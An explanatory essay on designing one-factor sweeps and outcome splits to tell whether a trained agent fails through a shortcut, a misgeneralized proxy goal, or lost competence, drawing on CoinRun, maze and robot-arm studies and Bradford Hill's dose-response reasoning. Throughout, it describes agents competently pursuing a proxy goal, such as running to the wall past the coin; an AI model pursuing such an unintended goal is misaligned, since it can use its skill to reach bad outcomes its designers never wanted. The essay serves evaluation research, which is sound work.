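# Varying one factor at a time to find out why a trained agent fails

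## What a sweep is, and the three explanations it is meant to separate

CoinRun is a platform game that researchers use to train and test artificial agents. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for touching a coin. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which it plays many levels and the training procedure makes actions that led to reward more likely. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

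The failure rate alone, recorded as whether the agent got the coin, fits at least three different explanations. The agent may follow a rule of thumb that happened to work in training. It may be competently pursuing something other than the coin. Or the altered levels may have confused it, so that it plays worse in every respect. The difference matters for safety because more skill corrects incompetence but makes a wrong goal more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues point out that incompetence leads to accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

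Evaluators therefore change the conditions in small steps and plot how often the agent fails at each step. Deciding whether the shape of that plot can tell the three explanations apart is harder than it looks and requires exact terms.

### Shortcut, wrong goal, lost competence

A shortcut is a rule based on a cue that coincided with the right action in training but may not elsewhere. In CoinRun, "keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way" would be a shortcut. The rule doesn't refer to a coin or any destination, yet an agent following it earns full reward as long as coins are at the right-hand end.

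The intended goal is what the designers rewarded, which in CoinRun is reaching the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that earned nearly the same reward in training, such as reaching the right-hand wall. An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it stays competent in new conditions but pursues a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this more precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* by sorting a game's levels into two kinds. On a "non-distinguishing" level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there cannot penalize such a policy. On a "distinguishing" level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. The original CoinRun training had no distinguishing levels.

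General degradation means that the agent becomes less competent at everything as conditions move away from training. It dies, gets stuck or wanders about, and reaches neither the coin nor the wall. Heavier gravity or a noisy camera is enough to cause this, even if every cue keeps its meaning.

The three explanations can also apply together. An agent with a proxy goal may pursue it skilfully in mildly altered levels but lose that skill in heavily altered ones.

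### When a wrong rule is also a wrong goal

The first two explanations are the hardest to tell apart. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization resembles what researchers on image classifiers and similar systems call shortcut learning, but involves shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. A shortcut policy is a wrong link from observation to action, whereas a shortcut reward function is a wrong standard of success, which the agent may pursue by whatever actions the situation calls for. If the way to the end of a level first leads left, a "keep going right" policy runs into a dead end, while an agent that seeks the far wall turns around.

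The line is thin all the same. Any goal that an agent has learned to pursue exists in the agent as a policy, and for any policy one can write down a reward function that pays for doing exactly what the policy does. So the question becomes which description explains the behavior better, and Langosco and colleagues turn that into a formula. Let τ be the recorded course of an episode, R a reward function, and d a bare policy, which they call a device. The weights w express how plausible each candidate was before anyone watched the agent play:

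$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,w(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,w(d)$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its episodes, its behavior looks more like pursuing some goal than following some arbitrary rule.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If the simple device "keep going right" starts with a high weight, the device description can win, but with a low starting weight the same episodes count as goal-directed. One appealing way to find p(τ | R), training agents on R and recording what they do, is also computationally intractable. The team worked out the mixtures explicitly only in a small grid world.

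The CoinRun agent is a borderline case between pursuing a goal and following a shortcut policy. Langosco and colleagues ascribe to it the proxy goal "move right", which their follow-up tests favored over "move to the wall". This goal is very close to a shortcut policy, but the agent still dodges enemies and clears obstacles in levels it has never seen, which supports calling it a goal.

### Sweep, dose, failure curve and outcome split

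A sweep is a series of evaluations in which one factor takes several ordered values while everything else stays fixed. The dose is the factor's value in a given evaluation, such as a 14 cm displacement of the object a robot arm has to pick up. Plotting the failure rate against the dose gives the failure curve. The curve has a threshold where the failure rate rises from low to high within a narrow range of doses.

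A failure curve counts every trial in which the agent doesn't reach the coin as the same kind of failure. An outcome split instead records whether the agent reached the intended goal, competently reached the proxy goal, or reached neither. This separates a wrong goal from lost competence quite well, because a degraded agent produces many trials in which it reaches neither goal. It is much less useful for separating a wrong goal from a shortcut, since an agent that keeps going right usually ends up in the same place as one that is trying to get to the wall.

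The split isn't very useful unless both outcomes are measured on the same trials. Langosco and colleagues plot two outcomes for their CoinRun agents, but they counted deaths and stuck agents on the training levels and missed coins on the levels with a randomly placed coin. An agent could be skilful on the training levels and clumsy on the altered ones, and those two rates would not reveal it. Successes also need checking, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it anyway. The team therefore also worked out how often a player would touch an invisible coin by accident.

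Some trials are infeasible, meaning that no agent could pass them, for example because the object is out of reach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that some of their test mazes have no solution, and they treat the scores of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the best that could be expected. A constant share of infeasible trials only raises the whole failure curve, but a share that grows with the dose makes the curve climb even for a flawless agent.

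### Testing one agent, or training many

Evaluators can vary the dose either in the test or in training. In a test-side sweep, they test one trained agent at many doses. In a training-side sweep, they train many agents, each at a different dose, and give them all the same test.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did both in a maze where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. For the test-side version, they took one trained agent from each training setup and ran it on 122 mazes that differed only in where the cheese was. This gave them a map of where that agent fails. They had trained eight agents for each setup, each with a different seed (the random starting point of a training run), and the other seven may fail in other squares.

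In the training-side version, the team varied the share of training mazes in which the cheese was away from its usual corner, so that heading for the corner no longer meant heading for the cheese. The share ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the team also trained agents with none and with all of the mazes changed this way. They then tested every agent only on mazes of this kind. A curve from this kind of sweep describes a training recipe, and it measures something different, which is how much contrary evidence training must include before the agent stops following the proxy.

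Here the dose is the amount of the remedy. A larger dose should reduce failures, so the curve falls where a test-side curve would rise, and a threshold marks the dose at which the remedy starts to work. The threshold doesn't show how far the goal can move before a given agent fails. The CoinRun experiment in which Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin moved during training is also a training-side sweep.

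When a sweep varies a training factor, the average failure rate at a given dose can hide differences between the trained agents. If the average is 50%, each agent may fail on half the levels, or half the agents may have learned the intended goal and never fail while the rest learned the proxy and always fail. Only results broken down by seed can distinguish these cases.

### What "one factor" requires

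"We changed one thing" is easy to say and surprisingly hard to make true. It helps to begin by naming the part of the environment that changes. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a scheme for this. They break a single step of interaction into the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r, and write the probability of the whole as a product:

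$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

An experimenter can change each factor on the right while holding the other four fixed. The state is a separate factor only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce every later state.

| Part that changes | What it determines | Example of a factor to sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | where everything is at the outset | distance of the goal from its usual place |
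| Observations | what the agent sees of a given state | camera angle, sensor noise |
| Policy implementation | how a policy turns into executed actions | numerical precision of the network |
| Dynamics | what follows from a given action | gravity, friction |
| Reward | what a given outcome pays | noise added to the reward |

The reward row is a special case because a policy that has stopped learning normally doesn't respond to reward. Changing the reward at test time therefore changes the policy's score but not its behavior. A reward sweep meant to change behavior has to vary the reward during training.

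The experimenter has to control the process that produces the data, because the agent's observations can't confirm that everything else stayed fixed. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7. If the experimenter changes that probability to 0.3 and mirrors the camera, the agent sees "left" exactly as often as before, although two parts of the environment have changed.

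People also disagree about which part a factor belongs to. Wibowo and colleagues count a new wall color that stays the same throughout an episode as a change of starting state, because they treat the initial scene as part of the state. In *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark for training methods meant to withstand changed conditions, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) put color in a separate category of "semantic" shifts, which they say act mainly through the observations. Neither choice is wrong, but a claim that an agent is "robust to observation shifts" means different things under the two schemes.

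RobustRLlib is a current benchmark that defines each dose precisely. For every test condition, it specifies where the change enters, which factor it affects, how the software constructs it, how large it is, how often the software redraws it, an optional schedule over time, and a random seed. In "parametric" mode, the software applies a stated value, scale, offset or displacement at a stated severity and draws nothing at random, as a sweep requires. The main grid varies one factor at a time over four levels, Q1 to Q4, and covers 220 altered conditions. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, gravity is 0.9 or 1.1 times normal at Q1 and 0.6 or 1.4 times normal at Q4. Training stops before testing begins, so this is a test-side sweep, repeated for agents from five training seeds with 20 episodes per condition.

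The four levels are still not quite a dose scale. Each gravity level pools an increase with a decrease, and the agent may cope with one much better than the other. For a simulated reaching arm, the setting that scales its actuators goes from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1 times normal, then jumps to 2 at Q4. That order follows the distance from the normal value, but a curve through the four points would join an arm much weaker than normal to one stronger than normal. One set of conditions consists of different kinds of interference with the agent's actions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no single number measures how far these are from normal. The benchmark also reports average scores, which get worse from Q1 to Q4 for both standard and robust methods. Without an outcome split, these averages don't show whether the agents became less competent or competently pursued something else.

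Doses of different factors are not comparable either, even when the numbers match. Wibowo and colleagues calculated from an earlier benchmark that noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced a simulated running robot's return by about 84% when added to its observations and about 34% when added to its actions. They warn against concluding that observations are the weaker spot, since equal standard deviations need not be equally strong changes. Chen and colleagues found a more striking mismatch in a robot policy that uses camera images. The heaviest blur altered the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal, while brightness changes altered them about seven times as much and barely affected performance. How far a condition is from training therefore depends on the measure, and the measure that suits the experimenter may have little to do with what the policy responds to.

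Even in a careful design, changing one part of the starting state can change several of its properties at once. Moving the cheese away from the corner also changes its distance from the mouse, and so the length of the route. If the agent then fails, we know that moving the cheese caused the failure, but not whether the agent failed because the cheese was away from the corner or because the route length changed.

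### Where dose-response reasoning comes from

The habit of looking for a gradient comes from medicine, where researchers usually cannot set the dose. In *The Environment and Disease*, the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) asked when an observed association justifies concluding that one thing causes the other. He listed nine things to consider and insisted that none was indispensable. The fifth was "biological gradient", or the dose-response curve, which he illustrated with smoking. Among British doctors, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. Hill said a steady rise like this "admits of a simple explanation". If light smokers had died more often than heavy ones, the causal explanation would have had to be much more complicated.

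The gradient helped because the doctors had chosen how much to smoke, so some other habit that goes with smoking might have been the real cause. The gradient made that harder to believe, since the other habit would also have had to increase with the number of cigarettes.

An evaluator with a simulator doesn't have this worry, because she moves the coin herself. If she changes nothing else and the failure rate rises by more than chance would explain, then the coin's position causes failures. Testing one new position is enough to show this. This kind of evidence is experiment, the eighth item on Hill's list, which he thought might provide the strongest support for causation. A gradient adds little to that conclusion. Evaluators who go on to plot one are trying to learn the mechanism by which moving the coin causes the failure.

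Hill deliberately left that question aside. He said that the deciding question in preventing disease is whether changing the environment changes how often people fall ill. Finding out how the change has this effect "may call for a great deal of research", he said, and action need not always wait for it. His lecture therefore gives less support for inferring mechanisms from curves than its fame might suggest.

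*The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* later restated the gradient to cover either a steady rise with dose or any other shape that a substantive theory predicts. It also warns that a dose-response pattern can appear without causation, and that a presumably causal effect can lack one, as with the effect of inhaled corticosteroids on lung function in asthma. According to *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century*, most dose-response curves are non-linear, and they can differ between studies depending on the population, the route of exposure and the outcome measured. A failure curve likewise depends on the levels tested and on what counts as failure, as well as on the agent. It can be evidence about the mechanism only if someone has first worked out what curve a shortcut, a proxy goal or a loss of competence would produce on that test.

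## What failure curve each explanation predicts

A simple model of each explanation is enough to derive its curve. These models use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and real agents are messier. The models still help show which features of a curve come from the agent and which come from the mix of tasks, the spacing of the doses or the way evaluators score a trial.

### A replayed movement

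Suppose a robot arm has learned to repeat the movement that worked in training, without using its camera to find the object. This shortcut still works if the object has shifted slightly, because the gripper opens wider than the object. Each task therefore has a tolerance, which is the largest displacement at which the arm succeeds. The arm fails at any larger displacement, so the failure curve of a single task is one vertical step.

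Evaluators often report an average over several tasks. Take ten tasks with tolerances of 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 23, 26, 29 and 32 cm:

| Displacement | Tasks that still succeed | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 14 cm | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 21 cm | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 28 cm | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 35 cm | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1 |

Ten steps look like a slope. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the arm tracks the object with gradually declining accuracy, although the arm in this model doesn't track anything. If N is the number of tasks and tᵢ the tolerance of task i, the failure rate at displacement d is simply the share of tasks whose tolerance is smaller than d:

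$$F(d)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : t_i<d\,\}$$

The shape of the averaged curve therefore depends on the choice of tasks. If all ten tolerances lay between 20 and 21 cm, the same policy would produce a cliff. Plotting each task separately removes the ambiguity if each task has enough trials. Pooling can also mislead in the other direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes how an average can stay flat and then jump because some examples get worse while others get better.

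### A cue that is right only some of the time

A shortcut can also rest on a cue that agrees with the right answer often but not always. Li (2026) analyzes this case in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, using a classifier simple enough that every curve has an exact formula. The classifier guesses a label from two signals. The invariant signal agrees with the label equally often in all datasets, while the shortcut signal's rate of agreement varies between datasets. Li expresses agreement as a correlation, γ for the invariant signal and ρ for the shortcut, and a signal with correlation c matches the label in a fraction (1 + c)/2 of cases.

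If the invariant signal is imperfect, the classifier switches abruptly from following the invariant signal to following the shortcut when the shortcut's correlation in training rises above γ. After the switch, its test error is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the shortcut's correlation in the test data. This is higher than the invariant rule's error only if ρ is below γ, and higher than the error of a coin toss only if ρ is negative.

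In Li's example, γ is 0.55 and the shortcut's training correlation is 0.80. A classifier that followed the invariant signal would have a 22.5% error rate everywhere. The trained classifier follows the shortcut instead and has a 10% error rate in training. On test data where the shortcut's correlation is 0.70, its error rate is 15%, which is still better than the invariant rule's. Where the correlation is −0.30, its error rate is 65%. The conditions under which a classifier adopts a shortcut therefore differ from those under which the shortcut makes it fail.

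These formulas also give the failure curves. Lowering ρ step by step on the test side produces a straight line with no threshold, even though the classifier relies purely on a shortcut. Varying the training correlation with the test correlation fixed at −0.30 makes the error rate jump from 22.5% to 65% as the training correlation passes 0.55. With the test correlation fixed at 0.70, the same switch lowers the error rate from 22.5% to 15%.

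With a small training set, the jump can look gradual in an average over many training runs, even though each run adopts one rule or the other. Li considers a learner that picks whichever of the two rules made fewer errors on n training examples, and proves that it picks the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−nΔ²/8), where Δ is the amount by which the shortcut's training correlation exceeds γ. In the example, Δ is 0.25, so this lower bound is about 54% with 100 examples and 99% with 600.

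Li also considers the case in which the invariant signal is always right. The classifier then gives the shortcut some weight, but never enough to change an answer. Showing that a system has learned a misleading cue therefore doesn't show that the cue will make it fail. These results are exact only for two independent yes-or-no signals, and Li presents the simulations as checks on the formulas, not as evidence about large networks.

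### A proxy goal

An agent that always pursues the proxy goal has a different kind of step. A CoinRun agent whose only goal is to reach the right-hand wall never fails while the coin touches the wall. Once the coin is far enough away that the agent can reach the wall without touching it, the agent fails unless it bumps into the coin by accident on the way. If a(d) is the chance of such an accident when the coin is at distance d from the wall, the failure rate is 1 − a(d). With a constant 20% chance, the failure rate jumps to 80% and stays there. If accidents become rarer as the coin moves away, the failure rate keeps rising after the jump, but that rise comes from the layout of the levels, not from the agent's goals.

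An agent pursuing the wrong goal fails as soon as that goal separates from the intended one, whereas an agent replaying a movement fails only once the displacement exceeds the movement's tolerance. A sweep could distinguish the two explanations only if it includes displacements smaller than that tolerance. If the tolerance is 5 cm and the first displacement is 7 cm, both failure curves jump at the first displacement.

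An agent may also be torn between two goals. A common model of choice assigns each goal a score and makes the probability of choosing one over the other a logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose the intended goal's advantage shrinks steadily as the dose d grows. The failure rate is then

$$F(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(d-d_0)}}$$

where d₀ is the dose at which the agent chooses each goal half the time and k sets the steepness. Let d₀ be 10 squares in a maze. With k = 0.5 per square, the agent fails in 5% of trials at 4 squares, 27% at 8, 73% at 12 and 95% at 16, which looks like a gradual decline. With k = 5 it fails in about 1% of trials at 9 squares and 99% at 11, and most people would call that a cliff. The mechanism is the same in both cases.

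Some evidence suggests that trained agents choose roughly this way. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in small mazes, then put them in mazes with two objects. For each pair of objects, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached one object first, the other first, or neither within 200 steps. They fitted a score for every object on part of the data and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs.

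That result supports the idea that such agents have something like a consistent ranking of objects, but it is much weaker support for the logistic failure curve. Accuracy depends only on whether each prediction fell on the right side of 50%, so it doesn't test how steep the choice curve is, and Brown and Young compared different objects instead of varying a dose. The logistic curve also assumes that the score falls in a straight line with distance, and a score that drops suddenly would give a different curve.

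### Lost competence

The simplest model of general degradation gives the agent a chance e of a fatal mistake at every step. If a task takes n steps, the agent completes it with probability

$$P(\text{success})=(1-e)^n$$

This requires, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) spells out, that errors at different steps are independent and that a single one ruins the result. Small changes in e then have large effects:

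| Error rate per step | Success, 10 steps | Success, 50 steps | Success, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |

In the 50-step task, accuracy at each step falls only from 99.9% to 95%, while the success rate falls from 95% to 8%. On a plot with five evenly spaced severity levels, this smooth loss of skill can look like a sudden drop, partly because of the spacing. Plotted against the error rate e, the success rate falls fastest at the beginning and then levels off. Plotted against severity, it stays flat and then falls steeply if each increase in severity multiplies e, as roughly happens in the first few rows of the table.

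The model predicts that, at a fixed dose, the logarithm of the success rate should fall in proportion to the number of steps. This prediction doesn't depend on the dose scale, and evaluators can check it by lengthening the task, as long as the extra steps are no harder than the others.

Real errors are seldom independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that with 99% accuracy per step the success rate falls below one half at 69 steps, but treats this as a baseline only, because an agent may recover from an error and because one error may affect the next. Its more general formula lets the risk vary from step to step. With λₜ as the chance that the run fails at step t, given that it has not failed earlier, the chance of getting through n steps is

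$$S_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-\lambda_t)$$

If λ is constant, this reduces to the simple model. If the risk rises during a run, the success curve bends down more sharply as tasks get longer. Whether the risk rises this way for language models is an empirical question.

Work on imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions, explains why the risk might rise. A small mistake can put the learner in a situation the expert never demonstrated, where another mistake is more likely. The resulting penalty can grow with the square of the episode's length, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes to the learner's inability to recover. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the penalty can grow exponentially when actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces in a robot's joints. An agent with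 compounding errors may therefore fail abruptly without having any shortcut or proxy goal.

A pass mark can also produce a cliff in the failure rate when the agent's accuracy declines steadily. Suppose a grasp fails if the arm misses the object's center by more than 3 cm, and the size of the miss varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. As the average miss grows steadily from 2 to 4 cm, the failure rate rises from 2% to 98%.

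Researchers have long debated this effect in language models, which sometimes seem to gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recounts how Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a count of the edits needed to correct an answer, and the sudden gains became smooth. It also reports objections, including that several tasks stay discontinuous under other measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that a tipping point remained when models were scored by the probability they assigned to the correct answer. A graded score is therefore worth recording in any sweep, to check whether the pass mark produced the cliff or the cliff still needs another explanation.

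### How much a shape is worth as evidence

Each explanation can produce a cliff, and each can produce a slope. The shape can still count as evidence, and Bayes' rule in odds form gives the amount. For two explanations A and B,

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{curve})}{P(B\mid\text{curve})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{curve}\mid A)}{P(\text{curve}\mid B)}$$

The first ratio on the right is how plausible A was relative to B before the sweep. The second is how many times more probable the observed curve is under A than under B, and the sweep affects the conclusion only through this ratio.

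Suppose an evaluator considers a proxy goal and lost competence equally plausible, and puts the probability of a cliff at 0.5 under the first and 0.4 under the second. After the evaluator sees a cliff, the odds are 5 to 4 in favor of the proxy goal. Saying only that a proxy goal predicts the cliff would be a mistake, because lost competence predicts it nearly as well.

A precise prediction can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose someone measures the gripper and the object and calculates that a replayed movement should start failing between 10 and 12 cm. If the arm is replaying the movement, a threshold in that range might have a probability of 0.9. If the rival explanation also implies a threshold, but one equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 40 cm, the probability is only 0.05. A threshold at 11 cm then favors the replay explanation by 18 to 1. Much of that strength comes from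 the gripper measurement, because without it the same curve would show only a sudden drop in success, which both explanations predict.

When two explanations predict the same curve, the ratio is 1 and the sweep can't separate them, however many trials it has. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "keep going right" and "reach the wall" predict the same curve. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) proves more generally that behavior can narrow down a goal only to the set of goals that produce the same behavior. If a hundred goals produce only two observable behaviors, watching the agent yields at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Evaluators then need a new test condition in which those goals would lead to different behavior.

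### Where the failed trials end

An outcome split can move the odds much further than a curve, because an agent with a proxy goal ends its failed trials at that goal, even if it pursues the goal only some of the time. If a failed trial ends at the wall with probability 0.9 for an agent with a proxy goal and 0.1 for one that has lost its competence, each failure at the wall multiplies the odds of a proxy goal by 9. Three such failures multiply the odds by 729, far more than the cliff did with an entire sweep, provided the trials are independent under each explanation.

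The 0.1 in this example needs checking, and running a deliberately weakened agent through the same levels would give an estimate of it. If the level funnels every agent toward the wall, a clumsy agent will often end up there too, and the ratio shrinks. The split also doesn't help separate a proxy goal from a shortcut, since an arm that replays its old movement also ends neatly at the object's old position. Changing the arm's starting position can help, because a fixed sequence of movements would then end somewhere else, while an arm that seeks the old position would still reach it.

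Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two checks of this kind before they described their agents' failures as goal misgeneralization. The agents still did well on levels where the two goals agree, so they had not simply failed to learn the game. The team also scored the agents by the proxy goal on levels where the goals conflict. These scores mirrored the trends in the real scores, which the team takes as a sign that the agents kept enough skill to pursue the proxy. This is better evidence than the failure rate alone. But the team reports the scores by training configuration, so readers can't tell how any particular failed trial ended.

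### The agents-and-devices test

The outcome split needs someone to name the proxy goal in advance. A more formal method considers many possible goals at once and uses the whole path the agent took. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare a device description of a system, which is just a policy, with an agent description, which names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action toward it, with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent after it has followed a path τ:

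$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)+p_{\text{device}}(\tau)}$$

Langosco and colleagues based their definition of goal misgeneralization (Definition 2.1) on this comparison. They tried it out in a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of path. The table's two middle columns give the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so a smaller number means a better fit.

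| Path | Agent description | Device description | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to the old position (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New start, random moves unless the path meets a memorized route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to the new position (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

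The test separates goal misgeneralization from capability failure, but it gives a successful agent the same value, 0.9999, as an agent with the wrong goal, so the definition also needs the condition about low reward.

The two verdicts differ greatly in strength. For goal misgeneralization, the difference of 15.9 between the logarithms corresponds to odds of about 8 million to 1 in favor of "agent". For capability failure, the odds are only about 14 to 1 against "agent", so an observer who started with odds of 14 to 1 in favor would end up undecided.

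Neither description fits the incompetent path, as the values of 72 and 69 show. Guessing uniformly among four directions gives a negative log-probability of ln 4 per step, or 69.3 over fifty steps, so the device description did about as well as guessing. Orseau and colleagues also constructed a system that turns whenever it faces a wall. Its path scores 20.09 as a device and 45.55 as an agent, where lower is better, so the device description captures a real rule. Both systems count as "devices", although only the second follows a simple rule. That difference matters for diagnosis, but the final probability doesn't show it. Measuring how well each description fits, relative to the length of the path, would help to separate a shortcut from lost competence.

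There are good reasons not to rely on the test for trained agents yet. Langosco and colleagues generated all the paths by rule, including the random moves that represent incompetence, so the table shows only that the formula works on clear-cut cases. They also had to choose which goals and devices to consider. They counted every accessible square as a possible goal, with equal weight. The agents knew their position, but the devices could detect only the kind of square ahead of them, so no device could follow a rule such as "in this column, go up". Some of the large margins for "agent" may come from that restriction.

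Agents that switch goals cause a further problem. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that heads for one balloon and then turns toward another. If the model assumes an agent keeps one goal throughout, the path scores 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device. Lower scores mean a better fit, so the path looks like a device's. If the model allows goals to switch, the agent score falls to 30.3 and the path looks like an agent's. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switching, so their version could mistake an agent that switches between two goals for one without any.

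The test also inherits the earlier problems of choosing weights and computing the probabilities outside small grid worlds. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That conclusion is compatible with the 2018 proposal, which presents the probability as subjective. An evaluator who reports a verdict of "agent" should therefore include the list of goals and devices behind it.

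*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures an agent's component skills separately from its performance on the full task. It then compares that performance with what the agent could have achieved by fully using its capabilities, on a scale from 0 (random behavior) to 1 (full use). If an agent scores low while its component skills are intact, lost competence alone doesn't explain the failure. Evaluators can't tell from the score what the agent was pursuing instead, and they can use the method only on tasks they can break down into skills they know how to test.

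### Comparing systems that differ in the suspected cue

Another way to look for the cause is to test a second system that was less able to learn the suspected shortcut. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) do this for detectors of synthetic speech in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. They distinguish domain shift (such as a new telephone codec), which degrades almost any detector, from shortcut failure, which affects only detectors that rely on the shortcut.

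They suspected that detectors were using silence as a cue. In a widely used training set, the silent stretches of genuine and synthetic recordings differ, so a detector can score well by using them. The team added four seconds of silence before the speech in synthetic test recordings and left the speech unchanged. For a detector with standard training, the detection cost, a weighted measure of its errors, rose by 64 times its original value. For a detector whose training had included trimming silence, it rose by about half. Telephone codecs, by contrast, raised the two detectors' costs by similar proportions, 81% and 68%.

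The contrast is real but smaller than those ratios suggest. The standard detector's cost started at 0.004 and the other's at 0.203, so almost any damage to the first produces a large ratio. In absolute terms, the costs rose by roughly 0.26 and 0.10. The difference is clearer when the team added silence to both genuine and synthetic recordings. The standard detector's cost then rose by about 0.25, while the other's fell slightly.

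A failure that affects every system can also come from missing evidence rather than domain shift. Removing all sound below 2 kHz more than quadrupled every detector's detection cost on the same test set. Rubio and colleagues attribute this to the loss of genuine evidence about how the speech was made, which every detector needs. The equivalent for an agent is a sweep in which more and more trials become infeasible.

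The same design would work for CoinRun. Evaluators could run the same sweep on one agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level and another trained with it placed throughout the level. If both agents' failure curves rise, the altered levels are probably harder for any agent. If only the first agent's curve rises, the cause is something it learned from the coin's position, which could be a shortcut or a proxy goal. The two agents should be about equally skilled on ordinary levels, because otherwise they would have unequal baselines, as the detectors did.

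## Coin position in training: how often the agent sees the goal moved

Langosco and colleagues ran a version of this comparison with a series of CoinRun agents. They varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly, then tested every agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. Failures should become rarer as that share grows.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent, and a level ends when the agent dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many levels as they need. With enough levels and training time, existing algorithms learned to play close to optimally on all of them. So if a fully trained agent misses the coin when only the coin has moved, poor skill is unlikely to be the reason.

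### What 2% of levels changed

The team's agents normally trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of those levels (about 2,000) greatly reduced the number of test levels on which the agent ran past the coin to the end. Placing it randomly in a larger share of levels reduced that number further.

This result suggests that the original agent failed because its training never penalized ignoring the coin. That is much more likely than the test levels being too hard or an unfamiliar coin position confusing any agent, since in either case it would be surprising if a few thousand examples among 98,000 ordinary levels were enough to fix the failure. But a level with a moved coin penalizes a "keep going right" shortcut as much as it penalizes the goal of reaching the far end, so the result doesn't show which of them the agent had learned.

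The sweep doesn't locate a threshold either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the CoinRun team tried no share between zero and 2%, so the failure rate might drop suddenly somewhere in that range or decline steadily across it.

The capability-failure curve comes from training levels and the goal-failure curve from test levels, so the first doesn't show how often agents die or get stuck on test levels. Suppose an agent runs past the coin to the end on 40% of the test levels and dies or gets stuck on 5% of the training levels. It could get the coin on 55% of the test levels and die on 5%, or do each on 30%. Since a death on a test level doesn't count as a goal failure, the goal-failure curve could fall only because more agents die before they reach the end. That probably explains little of the improvement, because moving the coin leaves the obstacles where they were. Still, an agent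 that goes after coins in awkward places may take more risks than one that runs past them.

### Coins collected by accident

Every curve of this kind needs a baseline like the invisible-coin rate that Langosco and colleagues worked out, because an agent that completely ignores the coin still fails well under 100% of the time.

In a replication in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the coin always on the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A scripted player that never looked at the screen, and switched randomly between moving right, right and up, and right and down, got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is only weak evidence that it was going for the coin.

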